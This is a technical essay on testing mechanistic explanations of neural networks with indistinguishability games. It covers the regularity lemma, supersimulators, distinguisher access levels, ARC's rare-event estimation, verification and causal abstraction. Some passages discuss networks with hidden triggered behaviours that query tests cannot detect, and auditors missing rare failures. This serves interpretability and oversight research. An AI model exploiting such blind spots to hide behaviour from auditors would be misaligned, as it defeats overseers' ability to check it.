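E[(g − h − δf)²] = E[(g − h)²] − 2δ E[f(g − h)] + δ² E[f²].

The middle term lowers the error by at least 2δ², because the correlation is at least δ. The last term raises it by at most δ², because f stays between −1 and 1. Each update therefore lowers the error by at least δ². The error starts at 1 or less and can't become negative, so the process ends within 1/δ² updates. At that point no test in the class has a correlation of δ or more, and setting δ = ε gives the lemma.

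An update can push h above 1 or below 0. The simplest remedy is to cut such values back to 1 or 0 after each update. Since g lies between 0 and 1, this only moves h closer to g, so the bound on the number of updates still holds. Trevisan and colleagues instead cut back a running total of the updates. This makes the analysis harder, but the final simulator is simple: a weighted sum of tests, cut back once at the end.

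The same construction also bounds the size of h. For each update, h runs one additional distinguisher twice, once with "yes" and once with "no", and uses a few operations to scale and add the result. With s = 1 million and ε = 0.01, the process makes at most 10,000 updates, so h needs at most tens of billions of operations.

One update is enough in the earlier example, where the network's probabilities are 0.9 on type A and 0.5 on type B and the simulator's is always 0.7. The best distinguisher has f = +1 on A and f = −1 on B, and its correlation with the error is ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.2. With δ = 0.2, the update adds 0.2 on type A and subtracts 0.2 on type B. The simulator then predicts 0.9 and 0.5, and its mean squared error falls from 0.04 to 0, a drop of δ².

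A weaker class of tests gives a worse result. Suppose the only test outputs 1 for a yes on type A, so that f is 1 on A and 0 on B, and δ is 0.08. The test's correlation is 0.1, so the simulator's prediction for type A rises to 0.78. The correlation is then 0.06, which is below δ, so the process stops. The prediction for type B is still 0.7, although the network answers yes on type B only half the time, because the class has no test for type B.

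Trevisan and colleagues also prove the theorem with game theory. One player picks a simulator of limited size, the other picks a test, and the second player's score is the test's correlation with g − h. By the min-max theorem, either there is a random mixture of simulators that no test can distinguish from g, or there is a random mixture of tests that distinguishes every simulator from g. They rule out the second case by constructing an h for any mixture of tests. They group the inputs by the value the mixture assigns to them and let h equal g's average within each group. The mixture can't distinguish this h from g because it gives all inputs in a group the same value. This proof gives a larger simulator, about 1/ε⁴ times the size of the tests instead of 1/ε².

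### Why existence alone is no achievement

The lemma makes no assumption about how g works. Trevisan and colleagues stress that it covers random functions and functions that are very hard to compute even on average. For such functions, h can't agree with g on most inputs, but it still passes because no test in the class can distinguish the inputs where h is too high from those where it is too low.

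Every network with yes-or-no answers has a simulator that passes every test of size s. Saying that a particular network has one is therefore informative only with further conditions, such as a limit on the simulator's size or a requirement that people can read it.

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) show in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* that ordinary fitting is usually enough to find such a simulator, without the proof's special procedure. Suppose someone fits a neural network with n nodes to yes-or-no labels and reaches the lowest squared error possible at that size. For all but at most (k + 2)/α values of n, every test that a network with k nodes can compute has a correlation of at most √α with the remaining error. These tests may use the fitted network's prediction as well as the input. If the labels are answers from g, the fitted network is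 a simulator of g that passes these tests.

The argument uses the update from the regularity lemma. If a test with k nodes still had a correlation above √α, adding it to the fitted network of n nodes would give a network of about n + k nodes with an error lower by more than α. That can happen only if the best possible error falls by more than α between n and about n + k nodes. The best possible error starts at 1 or less and never rises with size, so such a drop can follow only a limited number of sizes, which Błasiok and colleagues call "unlucky". With tests of 1,000 nodes and a tolerance of 0.1, at most 100,200 sizes are unlucky, so a size picked at random below 100 million has at most about a 0.1% chance of being unlucky.

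The theorem concerns the best network of each size, which gradient descent may not find, and the paper states that it proves nothing about particular training algorithms. Still, the result shows that passing a test of this kind means little by itself, because a second opaque network trained to copy the first can pass every such test without explaining anything.

Cao and Vempala prove a counterpart for text. Their k-token tests are recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and keep a working memory. If a test has advantage α, the correction multiplies the model's probability for each continuation on which the test outputs 1 by e^−α, then rescales the probabilities. Correcting suitably spaced blocks of k tokens lowers the average loss per token by at least α²/(4k). A model that guesses uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has a loss of about 10.8 per token, so with k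 = 10 and α = 0.1 it can be corrected at most about 43,000 times, however long the documents are.

Cao and Vempala avoid carrying out these corrections by training a model, then a slightly larger one, and keeping the first if the second improves the loss by less than ε²/4k. If a test had advantage above ε against the first model, the larger model could have included the correction and improved the loss by more than ε²/4k. Two sizes are enough with probability at least 0.9.

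The resulting model needs a number of nodes proportional to k²(ℓ + k)/ε⁴, where ℓ is the number of nodes in the largest test. The bound on its running time is τ(k2ᵏ)^O(k/ε²), where τ is the running time of the tests. With k = 10, ε = 0.1 and the hidden constant set to 1, this bound is about 10⁴⁰⁰⁰τ. A simulator can therefore have a manageable number of nodes and still be impossible to run in practice, so a size bound should count operations.

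### Longer answers make passing harder

The exponential dependence on k reflects the fact that long answers, unlike short ones, are often easier to check than to produce. Suppose g outputs the prime factors of its input. A distinguisher can check them in few operations by multiplying them and comparing the product with the input. To fool it, a simulator has to output factors with the correct product about as often as g does, and no one knows an efficient way to factor large numbers.

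In *On the Complexity of Simulating Auxiliary Input*, Chen, Chung and Liao (2018) analyze how a simulator's complexity depends on the length of the answer. They study how to simulate ℓ bits of leakage, the information about a secret that escapes from a device. Building h is the same problem, with the input as the secret and the answer as the leakage. Their simulator is about 2^ℓ/ε² times as complex as the tests, ignoring logarithmic factors. They also prove that no simulator can be much less complex if it uses the tests as black boxes, running them without exploiting how they work, and meets one further mild restriction.

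For yes-or-no answers, ℓ is 1, and the bound on the simulator's complexity is about the same as in the regularity lemma. For one token from a vocabulary of 65,536, ℓ is 16, so with ε = 0.01 the simulator is about 650 million times as complex as the tests. For an answer of ten such tokens, 2^ℓ is about 10⁴⁸. No general theorem guarantees a small simulator that fools a rich class of tests on long answers, so finding one is an achievement.

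### Simulators smaller than the tests they fool

Every simulator from the regularity lemma is larger than the tests it fools. An explanation should be small, so we would prefer a simulator h that fools tests larger than itself. Trevisan and colleagues prove that this is impossible in general for a size fixed in advance. For every size s of at least n, there is a function g such that every simulator of size s fails against some test of size s × poly(n), where poly(n) is a fixed power of n.

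Their g comes from a family of hash functions whose values at any t inputs look like independent coin flips, with t set slightly above s. Any one program of size s is very unlikely to match a random member of the family on much more than half of all inputs. The chance is so small that, with high probability, none of the many programs of size s does. Yet g needs only s × poly(n) operations, because it can be a polynomial of degree t − 1 in a suitable number system. A distinguisher of that size can compute g(x) and output 1 if the answer it was given equals g(x). It outputs 1 every time with the network and at most 55% of the time with any simulator of size s, so its advantage is at least 0.45.

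Dwork and Tankala found a way round this result and the one by Chen and colleagues. They call a simulator that fools distinguishers larger than itself a supersimulator. Their lemma, in the 2026 paper that replaces *Supersimulators*, is as follows:

For every function g from n-bit inputs to yes or no, every whole number k and every ε > 0, there is a size s between n and n^(k^O(1/ε²)) and a simulator h of size at most s such that no distinguisher of size at most sᵏ tells h from g with an advantage greater than ε.

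In the regularity lemma, we can choose s before knowing g. In this lemma, s depends on g, and only its range is fixed in advance. This helps with the hash function, because every simulator of size s fails on it, but one of size s × poly(n) can compute it exactly, which leaves distinguishers of any size with no advantage. Even if a function is built so that simulators of one size fail, a simulator of another size may still work, and this lemma needs only one size that works.

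The proof uses the same updates as before but lets the class of distinguishers grow. At each stage, the class contains all distinguishers whose size is at most the kth power of the current simulator's size. If one of them succeeds, the update adds it to h. The limit on the number of updates still applies because it depends only on the tolerance. The updates must therefore stop at a stage where no allowed distinguisher succeeds, and the simulator at that stage is the supersimulator.

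Dwork and Tankala compare this reasoning with the unlucky sizes in Błasiok and colleagues. In both cases, accuracy can make only a limited number of large jumps as size increases, so there must be a size at which it doesn't make one.

The drawback is that each update raises the size of h to about the kth power, so after t updates the size is about n^(kᵗ). With n = 1,000 and k = 2, the size grows from 10³ to 10⁶, 10¹², 10²⁴ and 10⁴⁸ over four updates. The paper's example uses k = 100 and ε = 1/10. The simulator then fools distinguishers of size up to s¹⁰⁰, where s is somewhere between n and n^(10³⁰⁰).

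For fixed k and ε, this upper limit is a polynomial in n, which is what complexity theorists want. For a single network it provides no information, because n^(10³⁰⁰) is larger than 2ⁿ for every input length up to about 10³⁰³ bits, and a simulator can store the network's answer to every input using roughly 2ⁿ operations. Requiring h to fool only distinguishers ten times its own size doesn't help much, because each update still multiplies h's size by about ten, and 100 updates multiply it by about 10¹⁰⁰.

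These are worst-case figures, and for a particular network the process might stop after a few updates. Researchers can't predict from the theory when it will stop, so they would have to search for distinguishers that succeed. Dwork and Tankala note that a supersimulator, which fools distinguishers slightly larger than itself, is automatically close to calibrated after rounding. Such a distinguisher is large enough to compute h(x) itself and check whether the answers are yes as often as h predicts.

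The lower bound also shows when a small explanation is informative. Suppose researchers fix s first and then find an h much smaller than s that fools every distinguisher of size s. Some functions have no such simulator, so the researchers have learned something about g. But this could mean either that g behaves simply enough for a small program to capture it, or that g is so hard to predict that the explanation "it flips a coin" passes the test.

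Another result by Trevisan and colleagues helps tell these apart when g always gives the same answer to the same input. If h passes, no program in the class of tests can have an average pointwise error much below half of h's. For example, if h's error is 0.4, every program of size s has an error of nearly 0.2 or more. An h that passes with a small error has therefore captured the network's behaviour, but if the error is large, no program of size s can reproduce that behaviour closely, and h reflects the limits of the class and explains little about the network.

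### Choosing the size bound

None of these theorems determines what s should be. One option is to set s to the amount of computation the auditor can use, which for the medical board described earlier would be the amount it can use on each file. The verdict is then easy to interpret, since it means that an auditor with this much computing power would not notice a difference. However, the verdict protects only users who have no more computing power than the auditor.

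The user's budget fits the argument from bounded users better. If several people rely on an explanation, s has to be large enough for the one with the most computing power. Checking answers against a short list of rules may take only a few thousand operations, but having a language model read every answer takes far more. A language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, uses about 8 × 10¹⁴ operations to read 1,000 tokens.

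That figure causes difficulty for the small networks that interpretability researchers often study. GPT-2 small has about 124 million parameters, so the Llama model is more than 3,000 times its size. A class of all programs that large includes programs that contain an exact copy of GPT-2 small, so an explanation can pass only if it agrees with the network almost pointwise. Someone who wants a less demanding standard has to lower s or restrict what a distinguisher may know about the network, to exclude tests that contain its weights.

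The same difficulty arises if s is set by the strongest available model, a bound that would cover nearly everyone who works with existing systems. When the network to be explained is itself the strongest model, s is about the size of g, so the standard is already close to pointwise agreement. The standard also changes whenever a stronger model is released.

The bound s limits the computation used to run a distinguisher, not the computation used to find one. Dwork and colleagues describe an auditor who tries every distinguisher in the class in turn. This is infeasible even for small programs, since there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible programs of 1,000 bits. In practice, auditors train a classifier or write tests that seem promising, so they examine only a tiny part of the class. A failure is conclusive, but a pass usually means only that the search found no successful distinguisher, so anyone who reports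 a pass should state both s and how much computation the search used.

A verdict can therefore lapse in two ways. First, users may start running procedures that exceed its size bound. An explanation that is valid for size 10⁹ stays valid for that size as long as the network and the inputs stay the same, but the verdict no longer protects users once their procedures use 10¹² operations. This kind of lapse is predictable, because computing power gets cheaper. Second, someone may find a successful distinguisher within the original size bound that the earlier search missed, which means the explanation was never valid. This can happen at any time, because it requires only a better search, not a larger distinguisher.

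When a new distinguisher succeeds, h can be repaired by adding the distinguisher to it with weight ε, as in the proof of the regularity lemma. Each repair lowers the mean squared error by at least ε², so the limit of 1/ε² updates holds however strong the later tests become. At a tolerance of ε = 0.1, an explanation would need at most 100 repairs, provided that g and the input distribution don't change. But each repair makes h larger by about the size of the added distinguisher, so after several repairs h may be too large to read as an explanation.

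## What the distinguisher may sample, query and read

Two distinguishers of the same size can have access to very different information. Dwork and colleagues describe four levels of access, using their example of a medical board that audits survival predictions. With no access, the board sees only a patient's file and an outcome. With sample access, it also sees the predictor's probability for that patient. With oracle access, it can query the predictor for the probability it assigns to any patient, including invented ones. With code access, it can read the program that computes the probabilities.

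For an explanation, the simulator h takes the predictor's place. Dwork and colleagues consider access only to the predictor, because nobody can rerun Nature. But people can rerun a neural network, so the distinguisher can also have different levels of access to the target network g.

| Level | Access to the simulator h | Access to the target network g |
|---|---|---|
| None | only the input x and an answer | only the input x and an answer |
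| Sample | also h(x), the prediction for this input | also g(x), the network's own probability for this input |
| Query | h at any inputs the distinguisher chooses | g at any inputs the distinguisher chooses |
| Code | the explanation itself, as a program or a text | the network's weights |

A distinguisher can have more access to the explanation than to the network. A company's customer, for example, may be able to read an explanation in full but only query the network, while an investigator who has only a log of old conversations can't query the network at all. Someone with the weights can also intervene on internal activations, which is a different kind of test.

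### Access to the explanation

A distinguisher that sees h(x) can detect an error that it would miss from the answers alone. Suppose an explanation sorts prompts into two equally common kinds, using a calculation too long for the distinguisher to run, and predicts "yes" with probability 0.9 for one kind and 0.1 for the other. The network's actual probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. Half of the simulator's answers and half of the network's are "yes", so a distinguisher that can't tell the two kinds of prompt apart has no advantage. If it sees h(x), it can output 1 whenever the answer is the more likely one according to h(x). That happens for 90% of the simulator's answers and 80% of the network's, which gives an advantage of 0.1.

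Dwork and colleagues prove that passing such tests is equivalent to multicalibration, which requires predictions to be calibrated within every group in a chosen collection. If the distinguisher has no access to the predictions, the equivalent condition is multiaccuracy. In both cases a simulator of size O(s/ε²) is enough, as in the regularity lemma.

Queries to h make the standard much harder to meet. The simulator still comes from repeated corrections, but each successful distinguisher may now make q queries to the current simulator, so the next simulator must contain q copies of the current one. After t corrections, the size is roughly s × qᵗ. With 10 queries and 10 corrections, the size is about 10 billion times s.

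Dwork and colleagues also show that large simulators are sometimes unavoidable, if a standard assumption about the difficulty of a counting problem holds. This is because a distinguisher can use h's answers in its own computations. Suppose, for example, that g reports whether the player to move in a board game can force a win within j moves. Computing this from scratch takes a search that grows exponentially with j. But a distinguisher can check h's answer for j moves with little computation, by querying h on the positions one move later and combining the replies. The check is reliable if h is right about positions with j − 1 moves left, and the easiest positions can be checked without queries. To pass every check, h therefore has to be right about the easiest positions, then slightly harder ones, and so on up to the hardest.

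The actual proof uses the problem of counting cliques, which are groups of points in a network where every point in the group is joined to every other. The right value for any input can be recovered from h's values at random inputs, even if h is sometimes wrong, which may not be true of the board game. For functions like this, a simulator has to do nearly as much work as g itself, even though the distinguishers are fast.

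This extra power comes from choosing queries after seeing the test case. Dwork and colleagues consider a distinguisher that may query h without limit but loses access before it receives the test case, keeping only short notes. Cryptographers call this a lunchtime attack, after an intruder who uses someone's computer while they are at lunch. Such a distinguisher can do no better than the best one of the same size with sample access, because some program in the class already has the notes built in, whatever they contain.

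Code access is the natural assumption for an explanation that people are meant to read. Dwork and Tankala observe that a distinguisher with code access must be able to process the whole of h, so it has to be larger than h. They point out that the construction by Dwork and colleagues for code access therefore already contained supersimulators, although nobody had said so.

### When the distinguisher can run the network

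Access to g changes the criterion more than access to h does. Suppose the network is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same answer to the same input, and that the distinguisher can run it. Consider the test that outputs 1 exactly when y = g(x). If the answer came from the network, the test always outputs 1. If it came from the simulator, the test outputs 1 only when the simulator agrees with the network. So

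advantage = 1 − Pr[y′ = g(x)] = Pr[y′ ≠ g(x)],

where y′ is the simulator's answer. The advantage is the rate at which the explanation and the network disagree. No other test on a single pair can do better, because the two sources look identical whenever their answers agree. Indistinguishability with tolerance ε then means exactly that the disagreement rate is at most ε, which is pointwise agreement on average.

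Even a distinguisher with a very small size bound can make this comparison, because a query counts as one operation however large the network is. The explanation "it flips a coin", which passes without queries when g follows a rule too hard for the distinguishers to compute, now fails with an advantage of ½.

A network that answers at random gives much the same result. Suppose it draws a number u between 0 and 1 and answers "yes" if u is below g(x). We can treat u as part of the input and have the simulator answer "yes" if u is below h(x). The two then disagree exactly when u falls between g(x) and h(x), so their disagreement rate is the average gap, E|g(x) − h(x)|. If the distinguisher doesn't see u, it can estimate g(x) by querying the network repeatedly on the same input. Estimating a probability to within 0.01 takes on the order of 10,000 queries.

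Dwork and colleagues analyze one simple test for prediction indistinguishability, the stricter game mentioned earlier. The distinguisher receives an input, the network's real answer (1 for yes, 0 for no), and a probability p that is either g(x) or h(x). It outputs 1 with probability 1 minus the distance between p and the answer. Its advantage works out as the absolute value of

E[(2g(x) − 1)(g(x) − h(x))].

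For a deterministic network, this again equals the average pointwise gap. But an input where g(x) is ½ contributes nothing, however wrong h is. Suppose, as in the example with types A and B, that g(x) is 0.9 on half of all inputs and 0.5 on the other half, while h(x) is always 0.7. Only the first half contributes, so the test has an advantage of ½ × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.08, although the average gap is 0.2. Dwork and colleagues prove that if h passes the test, the gap is at most 4τ + ε, where τ is the average distance of g(x) from 0 or 1, whichever is closer. If g(x) is nearly always close to 0 or 1, with τ = 0.01, and ε is also 0.01, the gap is at most 0.05.

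Pointwise agreement is especially demanding for long answers. If a language model always chooses its most probable token, and a simulator predicts each token correctly 99% of the time with independent errors, the simulator reproduces a 100-token answer exactly only about 37% of the time. The equality test then has an advantage of 0.63, even though most of the differences might be harmless changes of wording. To keep such changes from counting against the simulator, the designer of the game has to show the distinguisher less, such as a summary of each answer or a verdict on it.

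The criterion is therefore looser than pointwise agreement only for tests that can't run the network on the input in question. Some users face the same restriction. An investigator may have only old records, the company may have withdrawn the model, or a run may depend on circumstances that nobody can recreate. The restriction also makes sense more generally, because someone who can run g needs an explanation to predict its answers only on inputs they haven't tried.

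The lunchtime rule is a compromise that allows queries only before the distinguisher receives the cases it must judge. For example, an engineer might test a network for a month and write up notes, then have to judge new cases without access to the network. These advance queries don't force pointwise agreement, because the argument about built-in notes applies to queries to g as well as to h. They add nothing to a class that already contains every program of the relevant size, but they could add a lot to a short list of tests written by hand.

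Dwork and colleagues argue that when courts use risk scores, auditors should at least be able to query the algorithm, because some checks that are easy with queries are infeasible with past predictions alone. The case for letting auditors query a target network is at least as strong, because a single query shows whether an explanation is right about the queried input.

### Random samples and chosen queries

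The effect of access is clearest for rare behaviour. Suppose an explanation matches a deterministic network except that it omits a behaviour that occurs on one input in a million. A distinguisher that receives one random input and its answer has an advantage of at most 0.000001, so the explanation passes at any realistic tolerance.

More samples help slowly. The chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in n independent samples is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ, which reaches 95% when n is about three million. Dwork and Tankala give a tighter version of the earlier bound for several answers. If the largest possible advantage on one draw is d, the advantage on k independent draws is at most

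1 − (1 − d)ᵏ ≤ kd.

In this example the first bound is exact. With 100,000 draws the advantage is 0.095, just under the simpler bound of 0.1. With a million draws the advantage is 0.63, while the simpler bound has reached 1, which no advantage can exceed anyway.

Now suppose the distinguisher chooses the input, and the referee returns an answer from either g or h. If the chosen input triggers the omitted behaviour, one query gives the distinguisher an advantage of 1. The bound for independent draws doesn't apply, because the distinguisher doesn't need such an input to be drawn at random. The same explanation of the same network can therefore pass easily with random samples and fail completely with chosen queries.

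As with the size bound, the game doesn't count the work of the search. The class of all programs up to some size probably contains one with a triggering input built in, so the explanation is invalid even if nobody knows the trigger.

Adaptive queries, in which each query depends on earlier answers, can find an error in far fewer queries than random ones. Suppose a network reads a whole number between 1 and 1,048,576 and answers "yes" if the number is at or above some threshold. An explanation places the threshold one too high, so it is wrong about a single number. A random query has about a one in a million chance of finding that number. An auditor who can query both g and h can instead try the middle of the range, discard the half that can't contain the threshold, and repeat. This takes 20 queries to find the network's threshold and another 20 to find the simulator's, whereas random querying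 would take about three million queries to have a 95% chance of finding the error.

This works because every answer narrows the search. But if the trigger is an arbitrary password and all wrong guesses produce the same reply, the auditor gains nothing by adapting its queries to earlier answers. More generally, cryptographic work shows that a network can have hidden behaviours that no efficient test can detect through queries alone.

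A system that handles ten million requests a day will show a one-in-a-million behaviour about ten times a day. In a long interaction, each input depends on what happened before, so the draws are no longer independent. The bound can still be extended to an interaction of T steps, such as a series of actions by an AI agent.

As before, suppose the network produces the first j answers and the simulator produces the rest. Lowering j by one changes the source of a single answer, and the history before that answer still comes from the network. If no distinguisher in the class has an advantage above ε on any such answer, replacing all T of the network's answers with the simulator's changes the distinguisher's behaviour by at most Tε. For T = 10,000 and ε = 10⁻⁶, the bound is 0.01.

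The argument requires the class of distinguishers to be large enough to include one that can simulate the remaining steps by running h and whatever the agent is interacting with. It also requires the bound ε to hold for the histories that arise at each step. Testing an explanation only on opening prompts doesn't guarantee this, because the 5,000th action follows a history that looks nothing like an opening prompt.

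### Estimating rare behaviour from the network's structure

A distinguisher's advantage is the difference between two averages, which are usually estimated by sampling. Sampling works poorly for rare events. With N samples and an event of probability p, the typical error relative to p is about 1/√(Np). If p is below 1/N, this error exceeds 100%, and guessing zero is more accurate.

The Alignment Research Center is trying to compute such averages from a network's structure instead. *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example. Suppose a catastrophe happens only when three conditions all hold, each with probability one in a million, and analysis of the network shows that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Finding this by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but estimating the three conditions separately takes about three million in all. This result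 depends on the conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the probability would be 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher.

ARC calls its target the matching sampling principle. The estimator receives the network's weights and an explanation in a formal language, at most a constant factor longer than the weights. It may run for as long as 1/ε² runs of the network would take, and its squared error must be no larger than the expected squared error of averaging that many samples. It must also be "mechanistic", which ARC does not formally define. Roughly, the estimator must deduce its answer from the structure and may not assume that inputs it has checked are typical of the rest.

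Suppose a network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs that the estimator checks, while a rough structural argument gives an estimate of 0 for its average output. A sampling method would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator counts only the 100 inputs it has checked, so it returns 100/2ⁿ, where 2ⁿ is the number of possible inputs. It can return 1 only if the explanation includes a reason why the network also outputs 1 on the other inputs. Requiring such a reason should help with rare failures, since good behaviour on every tested input is weak evidence about an untested trigger.

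An explanation could satisfy a naive version of the principle by stating the average. ARC therefore requires the estimator to answer a randomly chosen question about the network, and measures its average error over the questions. Indistinguishability is stricter in this respect, because a simulator has to pass every test in the class. ARC's explanations may be as large and as incomprehensible as the network, because an algorithm, rather than a person, uses them.

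In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) describe estimators of this kind as a generalization of proof checkers. A proof checker takes a statement and a proof and accepts or rejects, while a heuristic estimator takes a mathematical quantity and some arguments about it and returns a best guess. For instance, about one in N whole numbers near eᴺ is prime, so a range of 1000N numbers there should contain about 1,000 primes. When N is a billion, we can be confident that the count lies between 500 and 2,000, although proving it might take an infeasible amount of computation.

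One standard that Christiano and colleagues propose closely resembles the regularity lemma's condition that no test correlates much with g − h. They call an estimator f of a quantity Y accurate with respect to a predictor X if E[(Y − f(Y))X] = 0 over a distribution of quantities, meaning that X has no correlation with the estimator's error. Meeting this standard exactly can be very hard. They show that, for the expected product of jointly normal random variables, computing an accurate linear estimator is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any efficiently checkable puzzle.

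Experiments on trained language models have so far used small models. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares two methods. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the rare output, then corrects the estimate to account for the search. Activation extrapolation fits a probability distribution to the model's internal values and extends it to the rare cases. Both methods did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did better than activation extrapolation.

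Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied the same problem with transformers of one, two and four layers. They estimated the probability, between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, that each of 256 chosen tokens would be the model's top choice. On the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no input that produced the token and returned zero. The main extrapolation method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, because it recombines parts of different activations as if they were independent.

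Their own method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. It scores each internal activation by how close the target token is to becoming the model's top choice. It keeps the activations that score above a threshold, makes varied copies of them, raises the threshold, and repeats. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept in each round, so if a tenth are kept in each of six rounds, the estimate is one in a million. The estimates were less biased than those from extrapolation but varied more from token to token. Some were far too low because the assumed distribution of activations was wrong.

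Which method is best depends on how much each kind of error matters. Parulekar and Liu found that their method usually performed best when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, but extrapolation performed best when underestimates counted much more. In a test of an explanation, an estimate of zero is the dangerous error, because an explanation that omits the rare behaviour would then seem to agree with the network. The estimates are also difficult to check, because the reference values came from about 4.3 billion random inputs, and an event of probability 10⁻⁹ would be expected only about four times in that many.

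The strongest evidence that another method can be more efficient than sampling comes from networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which alternate between multiplying by a weight matrix and applying a fixed nonlinear function. It estimates a network's average output without running the network on any input. The method starts with the cumulants of the input distribution and works out how each layer changes them. The first cumulant is the mean, the second covers variances and covariances, and higher ones measure departures from a normal distribution. The update for a matrix multiplication follows directly from the weights, but the update for the nonlinear function is an approximation.

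For a network with a fixed number of layers and n units per layer, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a squared error of about ε². The best version of the new method takes time proportional to n/ε² when ε is small enough. With four hidden layers of 256 units each, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling while using less than a hundredth of the computation.

The advantage was largest for rare events. In one test, the method used about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples, so sampling would have been worse than guessing zero for probabilities below about 1 in 5,700. The method's error was under 30% for probabilities 100 times lower than that. An estimate like this could reveal an omission in an explanation without anyone finding the trigger.

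However, the method relies on random weights. In random networks the low-order cumulants matter most, but training can make particular high-order ones important, as *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), explains. ARC compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction, because every network starts with random weights. The inductive step, which is still missing, would be an algorithm that updates the explanation after each step of training. Depth is also a problem, since the most detailed version did worse than sampling on networks with eight hidden layers of 256 units. The current code also often takes longer to run than sampling, even when it performs fewer operations.

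The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026) describes the intended process for a powerful model, in which researchers would detect structure as training adds it, turn it into advice for an estimator, and use the estimator to predict behaviour that matters for safety. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, says that this rests on two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding an explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon, which he thinks is less than 50% likely. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

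### Proofs over a bounded set of inputs

Another way to deal with rare inputs is to prove that g and h agree on every input in a stated set. The proof doesn't depend on a probability distribution, and it means that no distinguisher, whatever its size, can tell g and h apart by querying inputs from that set.

For a small set of inputs, testing every input is enough. The template "The [noun] on the [noun]", with 1,000 choices for each noun, gives a million sentences. Researchers can run GPT-2 small on all of them and compare its choice of verb with the explanation's prediction. If the explanation fails on just one sentence, they will find it, whereas a million random draws with replacement would miss it about 37% of the time.

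Larger sets need reasoning that covers many inputs at once. Many networks use ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose a tiny network computes ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(x − 3), and the explanation is "zero up to 1, then rising steadily to 2 at x = 3, then constant". When x is at most 1, both terms are zero. When x is between 1 and 3, only the first term is nonzero, and the output is x − 1. When x is 3 or more, the output is (x − 1) − (x − 3) = 2. These three cases prove the explanation for every real number, which sampling could not do.

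Verification programs such as Reluplex and Marabou automate this kind of reasoning. They search the set for an input that violates a stated property, which here means an input on which g and h differ. If the search rules out every case, it proves that g and h agree on the whole set. If it finds such an input, a distinguisher can query it and get an advantage of 1.

The number of cases is the main obstacle. A network with m ReLU units can have up to 2ᵐ combinations of active and inactive units. Solvers can rule out many at once, but the worst case remains exponential. Transformers are harder still because attention multiplies activations by one another, so the computation is nonlinear even when the set of active units is fixed. Researchers can prove something about a small circuit extracted from the network, but the proof applies to the whole network only if they also show that the rest of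 the network can't change the answer on the same inputs.

A proof also doesn't show whether g and h agree on inputs outside its set. The check on "The [noun] on the [noun]" wouldn't reveal a network that chooses the wrong verb whenever a particular phrase comes before the sentence. If the set contains all but a fraction η of the input distribution, and g and h agree throughout it, then no distinguisher has an advantage above η on one random sample. η might be very small for a controller whose inputs nearly always stay within a known range. For a chatbot, any set small enough for a proof would cover almost none of what people type, so η would be close to 1.

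## Letting the distinguisher intervene inside the network

Even a proof that g and h agree on every possible input covers only what the network does when nobody interferes with it. Someone who has the weights can also pause the computation, overwrite some activations and let it finish. An explanation of the network's internal steps should predict the result, because the change affects those steps.

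Adding interventions to the game requires an explanation with parts and a map from each part to a place in the network. The distinguisher picks an input, a part, and a new value for that part. The referee secretly chooses the network or the simulator, makes the change there, using the map to locate it if the choice was the network, and returns the output. A table of inputs and outputs can no longer serve as a simulator, because it doesn't specify the effect of changing a part.

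The new value also has to mean the same thing in the explanation and in the network. A part of the explanation may hold "true" or "Texas", while the network holds a list of numbers, and possibly nobody knows which numbers stand for "true".

### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

An interchange intervention solves this problem by taking the value from a second input, called the source input. In the network, this is activation patching, which replaces an activation in a run on the base input with the one from a run on the source input. In the explanation, the matching part takes the value it has on the source input.

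Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) work through a small example in *Causal Abstraction*. The input is two pairs of shapes, with each shape a triangle, a square or a pentagon. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. Their explanation computes whether the first pair matches (Y₁) and whether the second pair matches (Y₂), then checks whether Y₁ and Y₂ are equal. They built a small network by hand to work this way. Four units in its first hidden layer correspond to Y₁ and the other four to Y₂.

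In the base input pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square, the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "false". Copying the values of the four Y₁ units from the source input square, pentagon, triangle, triangle, whose first pair doesn't match, makes Y₁ false. Y₂ is still false, so the explanation predicts "true", and the network outputs "true".

A rival explanation computes W₁ ("both pairs match") and W₂ ("neither pair matches"), and answers "true" if either holds. It gives the right answer on all 81 inputs, so no test of outputs alone can separate it from the first explanation. If its map assigns W₁ to the first four units and W₂ to the other four, the rival predicts "false" after the same swap, because W₁ is false on the source input and W₂ is false on the base input. A single query then gives the distinguisher an advantage of 1. This refutes the rival only in combination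 with that map, and someone could still propose another map.

The example is small enough for Geiger and colleagues' code to check all 81 inputs, the 6,561 ways to swap either part alone, and the 531,441 ways to swap both parts from separate sources. The explanation is correct every time, which makes it a causal abstraction of the network. In general, an explanation is a causal abstraction if making a change in the network, running it, and translating its activations into the explanation's terms always gives the same result as translating the change first and then running the explanation. The intermediate parts have to agree as well as the outputs.

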